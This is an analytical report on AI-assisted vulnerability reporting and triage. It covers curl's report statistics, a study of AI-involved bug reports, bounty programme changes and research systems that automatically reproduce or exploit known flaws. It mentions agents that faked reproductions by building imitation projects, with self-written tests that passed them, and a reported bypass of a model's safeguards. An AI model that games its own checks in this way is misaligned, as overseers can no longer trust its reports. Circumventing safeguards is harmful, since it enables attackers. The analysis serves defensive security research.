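A reporter can save the maintainers this decision by not claiming a vulnerability. In September, AISLE sent the team 160 problems that it had classified as ordinary bugs. Most were genuine, and the maintainers could fix them in any order and without a deadline, according to *Daniel's week* of 25 September 2026.

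### The cost of checking true reports

A good report can take longer to handle than a bad one. The team could quickly close an obviously invented report, although some convincing fakes took much longer. With a plausible report, someone has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it threatens security, and discuss it with the reporter. If the problem does threaten security, they also have to write or correct a fix, find which version introduced the flaw, and write the advisory. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing one issue takes hours to days, while the fix itself is usually quick.

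AI has made some of this easier. Reports now often include a working reproducer, which used to be one of the hardest parts for reporters to write. Many also propose a fix. In the OSS Scanner set, a few of these fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write a new fix. The reports are usually hundreds of lines long and repetitive. Stenberg asks reporters to begin with a short paragraph in their own words, partly because people who can't write one probably don't understand the flaw.

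Reports also overlap, because several people run similar tools on the same code. The team must read each duplicate closely enough to recognise it.

Stenberg's slides include an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large company's application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost about $128,000 in labour, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security sells competing products, and a team might sort the findings before reading them all. But curl has a similar problem, except that the person who runs the scan usually doesn't pay for the review.

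Making minor reports public seems to have spread the work somewhat. When the team decides that a report is only a bug, it can relabel it, and volunteers can pick it up. By 21 November 2026, the project had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any earlier year. Many of them also appear to use AI, and Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing their contributions.

### Why the reports improved

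Between January and March 2026, the project ended its bounty, changed its reporting platform twice, and began to receive much better reports. AI models were improving over the same period. curl's numbers alone cannot show how much each change contributed to the better reports, but they make some explanations more likely than others.

The choice of platform probably mattered least. GitHub may have kept some people away in February, when the number of reports fell. But the project received poor reports there too, and they did not return in large numbers when it went back to HackerOne. Reports on HackerOne were mostly junk in January but mostly accurate from March.

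Ending the bounty better explains why the junk reports disappeared. It removed the reward for sending many careless reports in the hope that one would pay, and the improvement followed within weeks. The main objection is that projects without a bounty had the same trouble. When Stenberg spoke about the problem in February, an audience member said their project had never paid for reports but had seen a 600% increase in bad ones.

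The end of the bounty also cannot explain why people found more real vulnerabilities. Discouraging careless reporters raises the share of reports that are true, but it should not increase the number of true reports, which rose several times over at curl. The most likely cause is better tools and more people who know how to use them. AI tools were already finding real flaws in December, while the bounty was still open. In April, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. He calls this an unscientific poll, and people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer. Still, so many projects are unlikely to have changed their rewards or platforms at the same time.

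Skilled people account for part of the improvement too. Over about a year, AISLE's engineers and their AI system found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the company's staff as well as its tools. By AISLE's count, 18 of the vulnerabilities published on the day of the October release came from a single audit. A few professional teams can therefore raise the confirmed rate considerably, even if the typical reporter has not become more careful.

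Publicity may have increased the number of reports. AISLE says Stenberg's post about the single Mythos finding in May prompted a wave of research into curl, but the number of reports had already doubled by April.

### How far curl's numbers apply elsewhere

Few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl. Its maintainers have run code analysers and automated tests on it for years, and AISLE's official outside audit was its fifth. The easy flaws are mostly gone, so scanning curl is a hard test. Stenberg concluded from the Mythos result that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many people in the industry saw the result more as evidence of how secure curl is. One project cannot settle that disagreement, because a model that finds little in curl might find a great deal in unaudited code.

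The confirmed rate also depends on who judges the reports. The curl team decides what counts as a vulnerability in its own software, and it has become stricter while under heavy pressure to reduce its workload. A project with a looser definition could confirm twice as many of the same reports. Stenberg gives no figures for how often the team has rejected a report that later proved to describe a real vulnerability. Since late October, outsiders have been able to read the minor reports and object to a verdict, which should at least make such mistakes easier to find.

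Other projects may find curl's way of coping harder to reproduce than its numbers, because curl has a full-time lead developer, an experienced security team and paying customers. Stenberg points out that the median open-source project has one maintainer, often working in their spare time. For that person, ten accurate reports in a day could be harder to deal with than ten false ones, because ignoring accurate reports would leave users with known flaws.

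## AI-involved bug reports in 101 open-source projects

curl is a single, unusually well-tested project. For a wider view, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, examined 120,918 bug reports that people opened in 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. By the last quarter of that period, about one report in twelve involved AI. Maintainers confirmed a growing share of the AI-involved reports they reached a verdict on. Even so, these reports were no more likely to be valid than others from the same project and quarter.

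The study covers reports of every kind of bug in public trackers, including some about security. It does not cover the private channels that receive most serious vulnerability reports.

### How the researchers chose and labelled the reports

Liu and colleagues started with the 100 most popular GitHub repositories in each of eight programming languages. They removed tutorials and lists of links, then kept projects that were still active in 2026 and had received between 500 and 4,000 issues since January 2024. They picked 100 of the 376 remaining projects at random and added the Linux kernel. The sample leaves out the busiest projects and most small ones.

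A language model, GLM 5.3, separated bug reports from feature requests and questions. It then read each report and the discussion below it, and recorded whether AI was involved, what the AI had done, how complete the report was, and whether maintainers had confirmed the bug. It sorted the 3,000 AI-involved reports into three groups:

- In 396 "AI-discovered" reports, an AI system found the possible bug first.
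- In 2,508 "AI-assisted" reports, a person ran into the problem and used AI to investigate or describe it.
- In 96 "suspected" reports, maintainers thought that AI had written the text, but nobody confirmed it.

A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, relabelled everything using the same instructions, and three people settled the models' disagreements. They also checked 500 reports from the first step and found no mistakes, so the models were probably good at recognising bug reports. It is harder to judge from a long discussion whether a maintainer accepted a bug. The paper describes no check of cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, a gap the audit of CWE labels also had.

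### How much AI use the study could see

AI-involved reports made up 0.7% of all bug reports in 2024, 1.9% in 2025 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. AI-discovered reports grew fastest, from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026. About half of them came from an AI system reading source code. Most AI-assisted reports began when someone ran into a problem while using the software.

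The real shares are almost certainly higher, because a report counts as AI-involved only if someone mentions or suspects AI. At curl, reporters soon stopped admitting they had used it. Part of the measured growth could also come from reporters becoming more open about AI. Undeclared use makes every comparison in the study less clear, since the "other" reports include an unknown number that AI helped produce.

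Maintainers also use AI, and the share of their replies that came from an AI bot or from a person who acknowledged using AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.40% in the first nine months of 2026. Bots wrote about two-thirds of these replies, and five projects accounted for most of the 2026 total. The most common use was investigating code, which is also the main work of the triage agents described earlier. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often these replies were correct.

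### Whether the reports were right

| Type of report | Confirmed | Rejected | No clear verdict | Confirmed, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| AI-assisted | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
| Suspected | 22.9% | 36.5% | 40.6% | 38.6% |
| All AI-involved | 31.2% | 20.0% | 48.8% | 61.0% |
| Other | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

When Liu and colleagues compared AI-involved reports with others from the same project and quarter, the AI-involved reports were confirmed 0.4 percentage points less often, a difference well within chance. The last column shows them almost ten points ahead because they are more common in projects and periods where maintainers confirm more reports of all kinds.

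Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the confirmed share rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter, after adjustment for project and type of AI use. A steady rise at that rate would total 49 points between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. The comparison above mostly reflects 2026, because nearly two-thirds of the AI-involved reports date from that year, so these reports may have started out much worse than the others and caught up. However, the researchers fitted the trend only to AI-involved reports, so the others may have improved too.

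Undecided reports are a bigger problem for the trend, because their share of AI-involved reports grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. If maintainers increasingly answer the convincing reports and ignore the doubtful ones, the confirmed share of decided reports will rise even if the reports are no better. The trend remained when Liu and colleagues left out the newest quarter, so it does not depend only on reports still waiting for an answer.

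The uncertainty is greatest for AI-discovered reports. Maintainers replied to fewer than 20% of them within 30 days. Of the 160 closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. Maintainers confirmed a quarter of all AI-discovered reports, but the valid share could range from 26% to 88%, depending on how many of the undecided reports are valid.

None of these rates is comparable with curl's 16%, which counts only vulnerabilities and not other real bugs.

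### Which uses of AI went with valid reports

To see which features of a report went with a confirmed bug, Liu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 68,773 reports with a verdict. It took account of the project, the quarter, how someone had found the bug, and how complete the report was. The table gives the results for the six tasks in which reporters used AI:

| What the AI helped with | Confirmed, of those decided | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
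|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing and testing | 81.2% | 2.25 | 1.16–4.38 |
| Diagnosing the problem | 65.9% | 1.42 | 1.07–1.87 |
| Suggesting a fix | 64.6% | 1.36 | 1.02–1.82 |
| Writing the report | 63.9% | 1.05 | 0.78–1.41 |
| Looking up information | 56.8% | 0.93 | 0.72–1.20 |
| Debugging | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.39–1.12 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A report with a 60% chance of being valid has odds of 1.5. Multiplying by an odds ratio of 2.25 gives odds of about 3.4, or a 77% chance. The confidence interval is wide, corresponding to chances from about 64% to 87%.

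Help with writing made no detectable difference. Diagnosis and fix suggestions had almost the same odds ratio, so there is little reason to rank one above the other, although only diagnosis passed the study's threshold for statistical significance.

These are associations, so AI help with reproduction may not itself make a report more valid. People who reproduce a bug may be more careful in other ways, and some bugs are easier to reproduce than others. A direct effect is still plausible, because a reporter whose test fails to trigger the bug can drop the report before a maintainer sees it.

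Complete reports were also more likely to be valid than moderately complete ones (odds ratio 1.59). AI-involved reports were more complete than others from the same project and quarter, but they were not valid more often. This could be because a model can fill in the expected behaviour and a list of steps without anyone checking them. If so, completeness is a weaker sign of validity in AI-involved reports, though Liu and colleagues did not test this directly.

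### Reproducers as evidence

Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers (23.53%) that reporters openly described as AI-generated, compared with 5.14% of the others. Because the sample is so small, the true rejection rate for these reproducers could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 40%. Maintainers used 13 of the 34 and asked for more information about the remaining 13.

This result is compatible with reports being valid more often when AI helped with reproduction. A model-written reproducer is good evidence only after someone has run it on the affected version and seen the bug appear. Maintainers can reject a reproducer and still confirm the bug by other means.

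Explanations in bug reports are less trustworthy than reproducers, whether or not AI wrote them. Maintainers rejected or corrected 59% of AI-generated technical claims and 55% of other technical claims. Even in reports of real bugs, about a third of the technical claims were wrong.

Two AI-discovered reports in the paper show that a report's presentation is a poor guide to its accuracy. In January 2026, Browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate a web browser, received a security analysis with ten findings. According to the analysis, a review by several agents had already removed 23.1% of the initial findings as false positives. One attack, marked "validated", required the attacker to control the address the program downloads its templates from. That address is fixed in the code, and a project member replied that the findings were not accurate.

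The other report, sent to the encryption library OpenSSL in March, was short and informal. The reporter said they were not an expert on the processor involved and ended with a smiley. With Claude's help, they had noticed that a function meant to stop if either of two inputs was missing would continue if either was present. The maintainer apologised for a copying mistake and promised a fix and new tests.

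Google's Chrome security team gives its own staff similar advice in Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*. The guide tells them to skip the prose at first and look for a simple test case that could plausibly work or a believable stack trace (a list of the functions running when the program crashed). If a report has neither, they may close it without a detailed analysis. The guide warns that models invent convincing accounts of how a program reaches a flaw. Other warning signs are nonexistent functions and references to unrelated CVE records.

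Liu and colleagues also tried out their own advice to provide a tested reproducer, check every claim and have a person answer questions. They submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. Maintainers accepted 37 (69.81%), rejected two and had not decided on 14.

The paper contrasts this with the 25.51% confirmation rate for AI-discovered reports in the main data. But fuzzing naturally produces an input that triggers the bug, and only 4% of those reports came from fuzzing. A closer comparison is with all fuzzing reports that had a verdict. Maintainers confirmed 73% of these, compared with 37 of 39 (95%) of the researchers' own. The researchers submitted no reports that ignored their advice, so their results show that careful reports can do well, but not how much the advice contributed.

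### RAVEN: scoring a well-written report

A model can now write a professional-looking vulnerability report from code alone. *RAVEN* (Jamwal, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with three agents. The first reads the code and looks up similar material in a collection of 1,321 CWE entries and 70 reports from Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. It then names the likely weakness. The second assesses the impact and proposes a remedy, and the third writes the report using Project Zero's template.

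Jamwal and colleagues tested RAVEN on 105 pieces of vulnerable code from a public NIST collection, using four Falcon models with between 7 and 34 billion parameters. Two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as judges. They had the code and the correct answer, and gave each report up to ten points for each of four qualities:

- structure, meaning that the report follows the template and fills in every required field
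- factual agreement with the correct answer
- the quality of the reasoning about the code
- the quality of the proposed fix

The overall score is the average of all four, so following the template counts as much as being right. The paper gives separate scores for one model, Falcon-H1R-7B. In the setup that produced its most accurate reports, it scored 6.14 for facts, 7.10 for reasoning and 6.98 for fixes, with an overall score of 7.29. Its structure score must therefore have been

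4 × 7.29 − (6.14 + 7.10 + 6.98) ≈ 8.9.

The reports were much better at looking like Project Zero's work than at being correct, and the overall score partly hides this.

The abstract gives an "average quality score" of 54.21%, but according to the results section this is the share of fixes that succeeded. A fix counted only if both judges agreed that it was valid code and removed the cause of the flaw, so this figure is closer to measuring correctness than the overall score is. But the judges only read the fixes. The evaluation did not include running them or a human check of the judges' verdicts.

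The researchers also tested RAVEN only on vulnerable code, so the results do not show how often it would write a persuasive report about safe code, the case that troubles maintainers most. They did not test RAVEN without its collection of documents, so it is unclear whether the CWE entries helped. The models are small, and larger ones might get more of the facts right.

### How reporting programmes responded

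Several organisations besides curl changed how they accept or pay for vulnerability reports in 2026. News coverage often attributed these changes to a single flood of AI reports, but the organisations gave different reasons:

| Programme | What it did in 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's open-source programme | Demanded better proof in March, paused most reports in October | False and low-impact reports |
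| Nextcloud | Stopped paying in April | "Illegitimate" AI-generated reports |
| Internet Bug Bounty | Paused new submissions in late March | More findings than projects can fix |
| Node.js | Stopped paying | Lost its funding from the Internet Bug Bounty |
| Linux kernel security list | Published new rules in May | Duplicates and ordinary bugs |

Google's programme pays for reports of flaws in its own open-source software. In March, its staff complained of reports with invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and of reports about bugs with little effect on security. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) opens by saying that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions. In the statement quoted there, Google makes a narrower request for "higher-quality proof", such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz.

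On 1 October, Google stopped accepting new reports of flaws in these products. It cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain and plans to give an update in the first quarter of 2027. In its statement, Google did not say how many reports were invalid, or whether "not valid" includes real bugs with no effect on security.

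Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, used to pay up to $10,000 for a reported flaw. Its published policy says it could not find a responsible way to handle the increase in low-quality reports. It still accepts reports, but only of problems the reporter has personally reproduced and can prove with screenshots.

Both programmes demanded proof before they were suspended, and this evidently did not reduce the work enough. Nextcloud's screenshot rule was in force by 13 April, about a week before the programme stopped paying. Someone still has to open each report to check for proof, and proof can be fake, like the debugger output that curl received in 2025. A screenshot is particularly weak evidence because the maintainer cannot run it.

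The Internet Bug Bounty is a fund, paid for by software companies, that has awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in open-source software. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne, which hosts the fund, as saying that AI has shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. HackerOne did not complain about false reports. The fund had spent 80% of its money on discoveries and 20% on fixes.

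The pause also ended payments at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* gives no other reason, so this case is not separate evidence about report quality.

Google had a similar problem with the volume of bug reports for its Chrome browser. By March 2026, it had received more outside reports than in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Google changed the rewards to steer outside researchers towards bugs its own tools are less likely to find.

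**Duplicates.** In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in a message reproduced in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). He blamed "enormous duplication" by people who find the same bugs with the same tools. Developers were spending their time forwarding reports and explaining that the bug had already been fixed. Because the list is private, reporters could not see each other's reports.

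The new rules in the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* tell people to treat any bug they found with AI as public. The security team had received the same bugs from several researchers, often on the same day. If AI tools make a flaw that easy to find, attackers can probably find it too, and secrecy protects users less than it used to. *Security bugs* also criticizes long, inaccurate reports and says that most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary ones. The kernel project's reasons overlap with Google's, although Torvalds put duplicate reports first.

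Google, Nextcloud and curl were all paying for reports when they complained of false ones. The Internet Bug Bounty also paid but had a different complaint, so payment alone does not explain which problem a programme has.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Requiring a working reproducer should discourage invented reports, but it does little about duplicates, since ten people with the same tool can each produce one. Public reports let people see what others have already found, but they do not provide anyone to write the fixes. A fund like the Internet Bug Bounty would have to spend more of its money on repairs to fill that gap.

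The kernel's rules rely heavily on reproducers. They tell reporters to test a reproducer thoroughly, and to doubt the whole report if the AI tool cannot produce one. They also state that a problem nobody can reproduce is by definition not a security bug. This is practical for a team with too many reports, but it is not strictly true, because some real flaws appear only under rare timing or on unusual hardware. Because a reproducer can also help an attacker, reporters should say publicly only that they have one, and send it privately if a maintainer asks.

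## CVE-Genie and AXE: when triage tools could also help attackers

A reproducer that confirms a vulnerability report can also be the first step of an attack. Two research systems, CVE-Genie and AXE, try to build reproducers automatically. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 known vulnerabilities at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE record, and AXE confirmed 12 of 40. In 2026, a stronger model turned some security fixes into working attacks within hours, long before most users would install the update. Even so, the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure stayed about the same in the first half of the year.

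### CVE-Genie: rebuilding a flaw from its record

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, wanted a large collection of reproducible vulnerabilities for testing tools that find and fix flaws. Building one by hand is slow. In an earlier project they cite, 43 security experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux vulnerabilities, or about ten hours per vulnerability.

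CVE-Genie works in four stages. It collects the record, the advisory, the fix and the vulnerable version of the source code. It then installs that version, writes an exploit (a program or input that uses the flaw), and writes a test that checks whether the exploit worked. In the last three stages, one agent does the work and another, called a critic, looks for mistakes.

The 841 records date from June 2024 to May 2025 and concern software with public source code. CVE-Genie uses OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, whose training data predates the records, so the models could not have memorised them. After three rounds of attempts, the system had reproduced 51% of the vulnerabilities. It did best on web applications in languages such as Python and PHP, and worst on memory errors in C and C++. If the average cost of $2.77 per record includes the failures, each success cost about $5.40.

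Some apparent successes are false. For example, when a model could not install the real project, it sometimes built a simplified imitation. Ullah and colleagues tested the system without critics on 15 records that the full version had reproduced. It reproduced only eight, and false reproductions rose by 47%, which matches the other seven out of 15. An automatic test had accepted these false reproductions because a model had written both the exploit and the test. Ullah and colleagues do not report how many of the 428 reproductions were false. The critics also reject some valid reproductions, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than 51%.

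### AXE: testing a suspected flaw

Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built AXE for triage itself. AXE starts from a CWE category and a location in the code, roughly what a scanner alert contains. It also has the source code and a running copy of the web application, but not the CVE description, the fix or any known exploit. One agent plans, another reads the code, and a third tries the plan on the running copy. A separate program checks whether the attempt had the expected effect, such as an unauthorised change to a database.

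Sajadi and colleagues used 40 critical web vulnerabilities from 2024 and gave each system up to five tries:

| System | Vulnerabilities confirmed (of 40) |
|---|---|
| AXE | 12 (30%) |
| Single agent with the same information | 7 (17.5%) |
| AXE without the source code, category or location | 4 (10%) |

All three used GPT-4o, which was already an old model, so current models would probably do better. The researchers identified the code locations by hand from fixes, advisories and public exploits, so AXE had better information than most reports provide.

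AXE's failure to confirm a report is weak evidence that the report is wrong. A maintainer who dismissed every report that AXE could not confirm would have dismissed 28 real vulnerabilities. Sajadi and colleagues therefore say that unconfirmed reports still need manual review. Of the 25 failed runs they analysed, four failed because an incorrect or misleading CWE category or description pointed the agent towards the wrong kind of attack.

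The benchmark contains only real vulnerabilities, so it can't show how often AXE would confirm a false report. A small second test gives some indication of this. The researchers ran AXE on nine scanner alerts about an open-source platform for AI agents, and it produced exploits for four. They examined the other five by hand and found no way for an outsider to reach the code. Three of the exploits used the same known vulnerability. The fourth used a flaw that had no CVE record, although the developers had already removed it from the latest version.

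In this second test, AXE took an average of eight minutes and 1.38 million input tokens per alert, about 20 times as many tokens as Favia uses to judge one commit. The AXE paper gives no cost in dollars.

### What attackers can do with a public fix

CVE records and open-source fixes are public, so attackers can start from the same information as defenders. A fix is especially useful to them because it shows which code was wrong. A record alone may be enough for easier flaws. Ullah and colleagues retested CVE-Genie on 15 flaws it had already reproduced, this time giving it only the description of each, and it reproduced nine of them again.

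A success rate that is disappointing for triage can still be good for an attacker. A maintainer needs an answer to every report, and a failed test doesn't show whether the vulnerability is real. An attacker with a list of 841 vulnerabilities can use the half for which the tool produces a working exploit and ignore the rest.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn fixes into exploits. The strongest model tested was the restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

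| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Source code available to the model | Yes | No |
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Flaws it turned into working exploits | 8 | 8 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8, the next-best model, produced two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

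These tests do not cover a whole attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, outside the browser. The Windows exploits only help an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues write that one person can now turn a month of fixes into working exploits in an afternoon, but their model produced working exploits for fewer than half of the fixes, and the Firefox fixes alone took 12 hours. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for a Windows flaw in 31 minutes, but according to Anthropic, that was the time it took to cause the first crash.

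Whether attackers benefit from a fix depends largely on how quickly users install it. Firefox updates itself, but its fixes appear in a public repository before they are released, a median of 19 days before for the flaws in this test. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a Windows fix to 90% of a company's devices, and forces a restart on day 11. The model was faster than both. Medical devices and industrial equipment can take much longer to update, because their owners may have to wait for planned maintenance or for new software from the supplier.

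### How soon attackers exploit disclosed flaws

Records of real attacks show a smaller change than these laboratory tests suggest. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) analysed 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited on or before the day the CVE record appeared | 28.93% | 23.43% |
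| Median time from CVE record to listing as exploited | 120 days | 80 days |

The median fell by a third, but this does not seem to reflect a rush of attacks straight after disclosure. About 200 vulnerabilities were listed within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in the 2024 figures and 194 in the 2025 figures. The number of newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number of CVE records rose 45%.

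For the 23% that attackers exploited by the day of publication, the CVE record came too late to prompt the first attacks. Faster patching could still limit the damage, but could not have prevented those attacks.

In its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026), the security company Rapid7 reports a sharper rise for serious flaws. The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities with a severity score of at least 7 that attackers exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The two companies count different sets of flaws, and each can count only attacks that somebody has noticed, so neither figure shows for certain how fast the danger is growing.

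Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. He concludes that the available evidence does not support the more alarming claims about AI. But this count is based on how defenders and researchers found the flaws, so it does not show how many attackers used AI to write their exploits. The data also end in June 2026, when few people had access to the strongest models, and Garrity expects the effects to take time to become clear.

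### Do defenders have the advantage?

A company defending its own systems can do things that attackers often can't: read its private source code, test those systems legally, and fix a flaw before anyone else knows about it.

Access to source code helps. AXE confirmed three times as many vulnerabilities when it had the code and the report's details. The advantage over attackers goes mainly to companies that keep their code private, since attackers can read open-source code too. Mythos Preview built its eight Windows exploits without the source code, so even these companies have a limited advantage.

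Legal access to a working system also helps defenders. In a test on 60 records, CVE-Genie failed mainly because it could not install the software or ran out of time. A company's security team can skip the installation because it already has a running copy with the right settings. An attacker can legally install their own copy of open-source software, but has to guess how a particular company has configured it.

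Acting early is probably the greatest advantage, because a flaw that users have already patched is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and the system's maintainers fixed it.

A finding protects users only after someone has checked it, written a fix and delivered it. Garrity notes that Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings, of which only 126 had led to published CVE records. Some of the rest may still be secret, and some are probably ordinary bugs or mistakes, like four of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities that Mythos reported in curl. More than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's deadline for disclosure. Defenders who can't triage findings quickly therefore lose much of the benefit of discovering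 vulnerabilities first.

### Restricting access to the strongest models

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It offered Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

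Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons for this caution. An outside analysis, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, supports them on this point. It draws on about fifteen benchmarks, distinguishes between finding flaws and exploiting them, and judges Mythos Preview a major advance in exploiting them.

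Anthropic later split the model into two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two versions Anthropic released in November are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos for security work must apply through a verification programme. Axios reports that OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cybersecurity models for vetted users.

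Safeguards of this kind can block the most useful part of triage. SecurityWeek reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, could search source code for vulnerabilities, but its safeguards blocked exploit generation, penetration testing (authorised attacks on one's own systems) and scans of compiled programs. A maintainer without special access could therefore use the model to find a suspected flaw but might not get the exploit that would prove it. Google, the Linux kernel project and others have been asking reporters for better proof, but blocking too much could leave projects with more unproven reports.

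The same request can come from an attacker or a defender, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it "a major challenge" to make safeguards both strong and precise enough. The company's published benchmarks do not show how much these safeguards hinder defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 89.6% for that model on a test of rediscovering known CVEs, but none for Fable 5.2.

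An application process also takes time and favours organisations that can prove who they are, which may be harder for a volunteer who maintains a software library alone than for a bank. Mythos users must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse. Some companies may not accept this for code with undisclosed flaws. Anthropic makes an exception for some existing customers and plans a version that keeps the data on the customer's own systems.

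Approved users can lose access too. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that both models were back by 1 July, with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. At first, only a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. A team that had built its triage around the model would have needed a replacement until its access was restored.

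Another approach is to share a model's results without letting users instruct it directly. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos to scan their code and get a list of findings, each with a CWE category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user who receives only a fix has no way to request an exploit. But users also can't ask Mythos to test a doubtful finding further. They still have to decide which findings are right, and a person must approve every fix.

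### Removing hacking material from training

Restrictions on access do not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot instead tried to limit the model's capabilities by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data and practice tasks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not want to publish a model that would extend what AI can do in this area.

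*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement, and attackers still gained a much more capable open model.

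Moonshot succeeded by its own narrow standard, since it measured a rival open model from DeepSeek at 85.7%. The result also suggests that a model can learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming, though some relevant material may have remained in the training data.

The cuts could matter most to small teams, which can run an open model without anyone's approval and without sending private code to another company. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their software. Moonshot's test measured exploitation, so it does not show whether the released version is also worse at recognising false reports. Attackers or defenders with enough computing power could try to train the missing skills back into the model.

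### Publishing the code

Ullah and colleagues decided to release CVE-Genie's code, its agents' logs and the 428 reproduced vulnerabilities with their exploits. They argue that the system supports defenders, does not find new vulnerabilities, and will do more good than harm. This argument leaves out the possibility that CVE-Genie produced exploits that others had chosen to withhold. About half of the 841 records had no demonstration of the attack in their advisory, and the paper notes that people often keep exploits confidential for ethical reasons.

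The age of the records reduces the danger but does not remove it. The newest were about three months old when the paper appeared in September 2025, but half of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck listed that year had been published more than 120 days earlier.

Sajadi and colleagues also released AXE, but they withheld the full exploit for the flaw that had no CVE record. They had asked a maintainer about the change that removed the flaw and received no reply. They ran all their tests on isolated copies and describe AXE as a tool for defence. Withholding the exploit offers limited protection, since someone could run AXE again on the old version of the software.

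Keeping everything private would make research on triage harder to check. Sajadi and colleagues could not compare AXE's efficiency with two rival systems' because those systems' logs were not public. Other researchers can use CVE-Genie's logs to examine its 428 reproductions and count how many are false.
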